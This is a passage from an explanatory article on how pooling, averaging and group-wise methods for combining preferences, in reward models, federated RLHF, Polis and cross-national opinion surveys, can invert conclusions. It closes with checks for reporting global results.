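X wins the pooled count with 51%, and its reward in the pooled model is 0.04 higher than Y's. X also wins in two of the three groups. But when rewards are averaged across groups, Y's is 0.76 higher, the gap a single group would produce if only 32% of its members preferred X. This inversion happens without winner-take-all counting, because each group's reward reflects the size of its majority.

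The inversion happens because log-odds exaggerate differences near 0% and 100%. Raising support for X from 50% to 51% changes the fitted gap by 0.04, while raising it from 1% to 2% changes the gap by 0.70, more than 17 times as much. A unanimous group would have an infinite gap, so developers have to add a loss term that keeps scores finite. In this example, Y wins the average if fewer than about 9% of group 3 prefer X. In the pooled count, X wins even if nobody in group 3 prefers it, because the other two groups give it 152 of the 300 votes.

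Whether a near-unanimous group should have this much influence depends partly on how strongly its members prefer Y. If one person chose Y in 99% of repeated comparisons, a large reward gap could show a strong preference, and the argument from unequal stakes would support giving it more weight. But 99% of a group may prefer Y only slightly. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so widespread agreement can produce a large gap in the fitted reward even when each person's preference is weak.

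Averaging percentages instead of log-odds would give X 51% and make it the winner again. X would also win if its 153 supporters were spread evenly across the groups, because each group would then have 51% for X and the average gap would be 0.04. Groups also have a reason to act as a bloc. If group 1 reported 99.9% support for X instead of 76%, the average gap would rise from −0.76 to +1.15.

Objectives that focus on the worst-off group give different results. If all groups share one reward model, the largest group loss is smallest when X and Y have tied scores, because scoring X higher worsens the fit for group 3 and scoring Y higher worsens it for groups 1 and 2.

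To maximise the worst-off group's reward, developers must also decide where zero lies on each group's scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the gaps between scores. This choice can change the best policy even when the comparisons stay the same. Leaving aside the penalty in step 3, if each group's two scores add up to zero, the best policy is to give X and Y half the time each. If each group's less preferred answer scores zero instead, the best policy is to give X 80% of the time.

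### What the experiments found

In Chakraborty and colleagues' main experiment, MaxMin-RLHF helped minorities without hurting majorities. The researchers trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Minority group in | Pooled, 10:1 data | Pooled, 1:1 data | MaxMin-RLHF |
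|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Balancing the data accounts for about half of the improvement in the first pair and most of it in the other two. The majorities also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF than under pooled training with 10:1 data. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

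Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. They acknowledge that it offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. It can also lower average performance, so they propose an adjustable compromise between average and worst-case performance.

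However, their training data already contained a winner-take-all count. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the winner and another answer, chosen at random, as the loser.

Later work moved to *federated learning*, in which groups keep their data and send only results to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated each country in the Pew Research Center's global surveys as one group. A separate model predicted how each country would answer, and the server rewarded Gemma for matching those predictions. The server combined the countries' rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive formula that favoured countries with low past scores.

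The choice of formula often made little difference. When Srewa and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting a distribution of answers close to each country's, the average distance was 0.05 and the distance for the worst-served country was 0.06, whether they used simple averaging, the minimum or the adaptive formula. In a test of ranking answers, the adaptive formula had the best average score (0.61, against 0.58 for simple averaging) but a slightly lower score than simple averaging for the worst-served country (0.45 against 0.47).

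A follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), found larger gains with a similar adaptive method. It tested three small models, with countries as groups in one dataset and American demographic groups in the other. The method gives a group with a past score of 0.6 about seven times the weight of one with 0.8. Compared with averaging, this improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28%. In most tests it also kept overall scores higher than training on the minimum did. The averaging in both studies already counts every country equally, whatever its population, so neither study compares group-wise training with a pooled count of people.

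In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 users in four equal groups and compared one reward model trained on all the data with separate models for each group. Half the users wanted elementary explanations and half wanted PhD-level ones, and they were also evenly divided over humour. The single model predicted 50% of choices correctly, no better than guessing, while the separate models reached 92%.

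When three-quarters of the users wanted elementary explanations, the pooled model's accuracy rose to 60% because it favoured the larger groups. A model that always followed the majority preference on the level of explanation and guessed about humour would score a similar 62.5%.

Sharing data was still useful as a starting point. A federated model trained across all four equal groups also began at 50%, but after ten short training steps on each user's own data it reached 93%, slightly better than the separate group models. Kim and colleagues explain that it had learned to recognise the styles without favouring any of them. Unequal groups weakened this effect, and drawing users evenly from each group during training restored it.

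### Giving different groups different answers

A chatbot often doesn't need a single winner, because it can answer each user differently. If half of users value only X and half value only Y, a policy that treats all users the same satisfies half of them on average, while one that recognises the two types can satisfy everyone.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm for optimising for groups that overlap. It keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. They prove that, with enough data, every listed group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

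The first test of the algorithm used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. In the second test, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of reader and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group, where 1 matches the best single mix for that group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
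|---|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, both pooled methods raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups, and they did worse for the worst-off group than serving coffee at random. The group-based method did better than either pooled method for every group and for the population as a whole, so there was no trade-off between the average and the worst case.

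This solution works for coffee and writing style, but not when the same behaviour has to apply to everyone, such as a rule about which dangerous requests an AI system refuses.

### When nobody knows the groups

Preference data often doesn't say which group a person belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups by alternating between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. Their method sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but it had been told that there were two groups. Kim and colleagues also infer groups from people's choices. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to validate such groups and recommends looking for evidence that the groups are stable. When developers name the groups themselves, it recommends checking that the model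 doesn't amplify stereotypes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't use groups. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range is a sign of hidden disagreement. They tried this on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, an ordinary pooled model rated a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A model that scored answers by the low end of their range did so 13% of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

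### Small groups and noisy estimates

Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough data from every group. PRISM, a preference dataset covering many countries, includes only nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, according to *PLURAL* (2026). *PLURAL* introduces a dataset with about 18,000 entries each for India and Brazil. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the error for a group depends mainly on how many of its own members take part, and halving that error takes about four times as many members.

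Small samples are especially risky when near-unanimous groups dominate an average. If group 3 in the three-group example had only 100 members, its 1% would be a single person. Training for the worst-off group has a similar weakness, because a group may have the lowest measured score only by chance in who was sampled.

One remedy is to start from a shared model and adapt it. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's data. This model mostly captures the majority's preferences, and *PAFO* then trains it further on the minority's. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts general reward models to seven countries in the PRISM dataset, and one version uses only the comparisons it identifies as specific to the country.

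Other methods collect a small number of human labels and have a machine supply the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 comparisons from Africans aged 18 to 24 to train a small classifier, which then labelled about 27,000 more. In seven of eight tests, language models trained with these labels wrote answers closer to those the group had preferred than models trained directly on all the group's data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses AI simulators to label most comparisons and asks people only where their answers should help most. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the gap between training on simulated labels alone and training on true labels alone. Both results depend on how well a machine can predict what members of a group want, and neither study asked the group to judge the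 finished system.

### Disagreement inside groups

A group's reward can hide a minority's preference, just as a pooled reward can. In the three-group example, 24% of the people in groups 1 and 2 prefer Y, but a system that gave each group its favourite answer would give them X.

In their theory, Brodkey and colleagues compare what a group's members would get if each received their own favourite answer with what they get from the best single mix for the group. If the difference is small, the algorithm comes close to that mix. If it is large, only the weaker general guarantee applies. Groups whose members share a favourite answer are therefore much easier to serve well than groups whose members share only a nationality or an age bracket.

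Overlapping groups help because developers can add a subgroup without removing the larger one, and the amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, provided none is too small. But someone still has to decide which groups to list, and Brodkey and colleagues chose their coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Separate guarantees for women and for people over 50 don't cover women over 50 as a group unless that group is also listed.

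## What can go wrong when an AI system combines country-level summaries?

Developers often know how each country answered a question on average but not how each person did. Combining these national summaries can produce an inversion, just as a two-tier election can. Surveys also have problems that elections don't, because they reach only a sample of each country.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national summaries for 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys. If *n* people in a country answered a question and *n*ₒ chose option *o*, the country's share for that option is *n*ₒ/*n*. The researchers compared these shares with the probabilities a language model gave to the same options.

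GlobalOpinionQA doesn't use winner-take-all, but information still disappears at each step from a person's answers to a global conclusion.

| Step | What disappears |
|---|---|
| Turn people's answers into a country's shares | Which answers came from the same person, and how regions or age groups differ |
| Publish the shares without counts | How many people answered |
| Reduce the shares to the most popular answer | The size of the majority |
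| Combine the countries into one figure | Which countries disagreed, and often how many people live in them |

The published dataset, *llm global opinions*, gives only the shares. Users can look up each country's population, but they can't work out the sampling error without the number of respondents. Most of these survey questions were also asked in only a few countries, as *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) points out.

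A language model can hide disagreement that survey data show. In one survey, 42.1% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally acceptable and about 31% called it unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. A developer who used the model as a stand-in for Russia would have recorded "unacceptable" as the winner, although more Russians chose "acceptable".

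### Which count do real projects use?

The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom self-driving cars should spare in a crash, counted both ways. Its global results pooled 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people. To compare countries, the researchers calculated an average for each country with at least 100 participants. The largest national sample had 448,125 people and the smallest had 101, so the largest had about 4,400 times as much weight in the pooled results but the same weight in the comparison. Neither count matched the world's population, because the participants were volunteers who found the website.

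Sometimes counting by country and counting by person must produce the same ranking. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked about three dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves several. People in all 42 countries ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability. Any weighted average of the countries therefore gives that order too, although the weights could still affect whether a majority accepts a particular sacrifice.

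Opinion surveys often interview roughly the same number of people in each country. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology*, for example, describes a United Nations survey with about 1,000 respondents per country. Adding up all the respondents in such a survey gives every country roughly equal weight, even though the result looks like a pooled count. The communications firm Edelman does this openly, explaining that its "global average" makes no adjustment for population.

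*Conditional Values* (2026) weights countries equally in some of its estimates of attitudes to AI, which cover 40,960 people in 24 countries. Andorra, with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, then counts as much as Indonesia, with about 280 million. According to the paper, the result is an average of these samples, not an estimate of world opinion.

Other reports count countries or give the figure for the middle one. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that a median of 16% of adults were more excited than concerned about AI, which is the middle country's figure when countries are ranked by percentage. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports a Gallup poll in which majorities in 18 of 37 countries, one short of most, expected AI to be good for their country. Without each country's percentage and population, readers can't tell whether most adults across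 the 37 countries expected this.

Projects that gather public input for AI companies usually pool their participants. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruits about 1,000 people through the online platform Prolific for each round of its Global Dialogues. It wants the results to inform decisions about AI development, according to its *Global Dialogues*. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, whom it describes as a representative sample of the globe. The index reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

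That description is too generous. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compared the samples with the world's population. If *p*ᵢ is a country's share of the sample and *q*ᵢ its share of the population, their score is

1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The average score by country was about 0.60, so 40% of the participants would have had to come from different countries for a perfect match. When Hadfield and Konya also split the countries by gender and age, the score fell to 0.34. An ideal sample of 1,000 people could reach only 0.79 on that measure.

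Weighting the answers can correct some of the mismatch, but it makes the results less precise. Hadfield and Konya estimate that an average round of 1,075 people, weighted by country, gender and age, is only as informative as a random sample of 189, which raises the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 7. With that margin, 58% would still be a majority, but the 53% who expect AI to improve their community's well-being might not be.

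OpenAI also pooled its participants when it sought public input on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and all had to read English.

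In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' opinions into criteria for judging chatbot answers. They tested the criteria against rankings from a follow-up study, combining those rankings by averaging each answer's position, as the Borda count does. In the original data, each prompt had only about 17 participants on average, fewer than one per country and too few for a meaningful country-by-country count on any single prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version of their dataset, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, often reflects the dominant views among participants.

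A much larger sample doesn't solve the problem if it consists of a company's own customers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews in 159 countries, but all the participants were users of its chatbot, Claude.

### Polis puts groups first on purpose

Some projects deliberately avoid a pooled count because they are looking for ideas that appeal to opposing groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for bringing public input into the training of a language model. It gathered this input with Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Polis sorts the participants into opinion groups by how they voted. For each statement, it then estimates the probability that a member of a group agrees:

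(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being exactly 0% or 100% when there are only a few votes. Polis multiplies the groups' probabilities to get a score called *group-informed consensus*. Suppose two groups have 80 and 20 people, and everybody votes.

| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
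| A | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 0.202 |
| B | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0.353 |
| C | 36 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 0.205 |

B ranks above A despite having 16 fewer supporters. The rule is meant to produce this result, because B has a majority in both groups and A has little support in group 2. But C also ranks just above A, even though it lacks a majority in either group.

The ranking can change even when nobody changes a vote. If Polis split group 1 into two groups of 40 with identical opinions, A would score 0.176 and C 0.093.

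*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a simpler score, the lowest level of agreement in any group. A scores 0.20, B 0.60 and C 0.45. Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change these scores. C still ranks above A, so a high rank under either rule doesn't guarantee majority support.

### Two survey questions counted both ways

No published study appears to have measured how often pooled and country-by-country conclusions differ in these datasets. But anyone with the shares and populations can check a particular question. Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a survey in GlobalOpinionQA asked whether removing Saddam Hussein would make the Middle East more or less stable in the long run. The table shows the answers from eight countries in and around Europe, with approximate populations, and leaves out people who chose neither option.

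| Country | Population (millions) | "More stable" | Equivalent number of people (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 145 | 31.8% | 46.1 |
| Germany | 82 | 63.6% | 52.2 |
| Turkey | 66 | 34.9% | 23.0 |
| France | 62 | 55.4% | 34.4 |
| Britain | 60 | 72.8% | 43.7 |
| Italy | 57 | 63.0% | 35.9 |
| Spain | 42 | 56.7% | 23.8 |
| Poland | 38 | 57.5% | 21.9 |
| Total | 552 | 50.9% | 281.0 |

"More stable" wins in six of the eight countries but has only 50.9% of the pooled count. A simple average of the eight percentages gives 54.5%. All three methods give the same winner, so this isn't an inversion, but people are much more evenly split than the count of countries suggests. If Russia's figure had been 28%, the pooled share would have been 49.9%, which would have made this an inversion.

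The other question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. Durmus and colleagues give the share choosing a strong economy in three countries, and the table combines these shares with approximate recent populations.

| Country | Population (millions) | "Strong economy" | Equivalent number of people (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 335 | 41.2% | 138.0 |
| Russia | 144 | 83.1% | 119.6 |
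| Turkey | 85 | 48.7% | 41.4 |
| Total | 564 | 53.0% | 299.0 |

A strong economy has a majority of the pooled count but less than half in two of the three countries, so this appears to be an inversion. Its share is also about 53% when only adults are counted. The simple average of the three countries' percentages is higher, at about 58%, so the conflict arises only if each country reports a winner instead of a percentage. These three countries are just examples from the paper, so we can't infer world opinion or how common inversions are from this result.

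### Real inversions and faulty data

Sampling error might explain the apparent inversion over democracy and the economy. Pew Research Center (2025) gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for a Canadian sample of 1,024 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points, but Pew's sampling and weighting methods increase it. Turkey's figure was only 1.3 points below half, so a survey with a similar margin of error couldn't establish which side had a majority there. If a strong economy had a majority in Turkey, it would win two of the three countries and there would be no inversion.

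The pooled result is more secure. If all three samples were like the Canadian one, the margin of error for the pooled share would be about 2.3 points, so the 53.0% share would still be above half after subtracting the margin.

Sampling error matters most when a report counts national majorities. If 52% of a country supports something, a survey like the Canadian one will find support below 50% about one time in seven. Among seven such countries, an average of one would be wrongly counted as lacking majority support.

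Interviewing more people doesn't fix an unrepresentative sample. Ipsos says that its online samples in countries such as Brazil, China and Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Such errors distort a pooled count more when they occur in large countries. India has almost 18% of the world's people, so if its sample overstates support by 10 points, the world figure will be about 1.8 points too high. A count of national majorities would change only if the error moved India's measured support across 50%.

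Weighting a survey sample to correct it can leave a country's result uncertain. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, the weighted results for India and South Africa depended heavily on a small number of less educated respondents. Preferences for safety in China and India were statistically significant only without the weights, although their direction was the same with and without them.

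When an AI model estimates the national opinions, errors in its estimates can also affect the result. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combined a model's predictions for separate groups and found that giving every group equal weight produced the best results overall, probably because the predictions tended to be worse for the groups that would otherwise have had the most weight. Equal weighting can therefore make a system more accurate without being a fairer way to combine people's actual opinions, and the paper doesn't claim that it is always best.

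A real inversion would remain even if every national figure were exact. To check for one, an analyst can use the reported shares to count by country and to count everyone together, then repeat both counts while varying the shares within their margins of error and allowing for known gaps in the samples. If the winners still differ, the conflict comes from how the countries' votes combine.

### How to check a global result

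These problems suggest several checks for anyone who combines national summaries:

1. **Keep the shares and the group sizes.** The dataset should include the number of respondents, the population each sample represents, and how many people didn't answer.
2. **Calculate both counts.** A report should give the population-weighted share next to the number of countries with a majority. Adding the equal-country average shows whether a conflict comes from the countries' different sizes or from reducing each one to a winner.
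3. **Report how close the counts are to changing.** In the Iraq example, the pooled winner would change if Russia's figure fell by about 3.5 points. In the other example, a rise of 1.4 points in Turkey would remove the inversion.
4. **Try other reasonable groupings and weights.** If Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain counted as one unit in the Iraq example, the result would change from six to two to a tie of two to two.

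Leaving out one country at a time is also a useful check. Without Russia, the pooled share for a strong economy falls from 53% to about 43%, so that majority depends on one country. In the Iraq example, leaving out Russia raises the share for "more stable" from 51% to about 58%.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used similar checks in testing how well language models simulate national opinions. Its main analysis gave 11 subject areas equal weight. The main conclusions held when every question had equal weight instead, and when each subject area was left out in turn.

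Such checks can't show whether countries should count equally, which depends on whether nations deserve weight as nations. Hadfield and Konya count each person equally but let researchers substitute other targets. They also offer a version of their index based on the square root of each group's population share, which gives small groups more weight than a pooled count would. For contested questions, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for different subgroups or weightings instead of a single definitive ranking.
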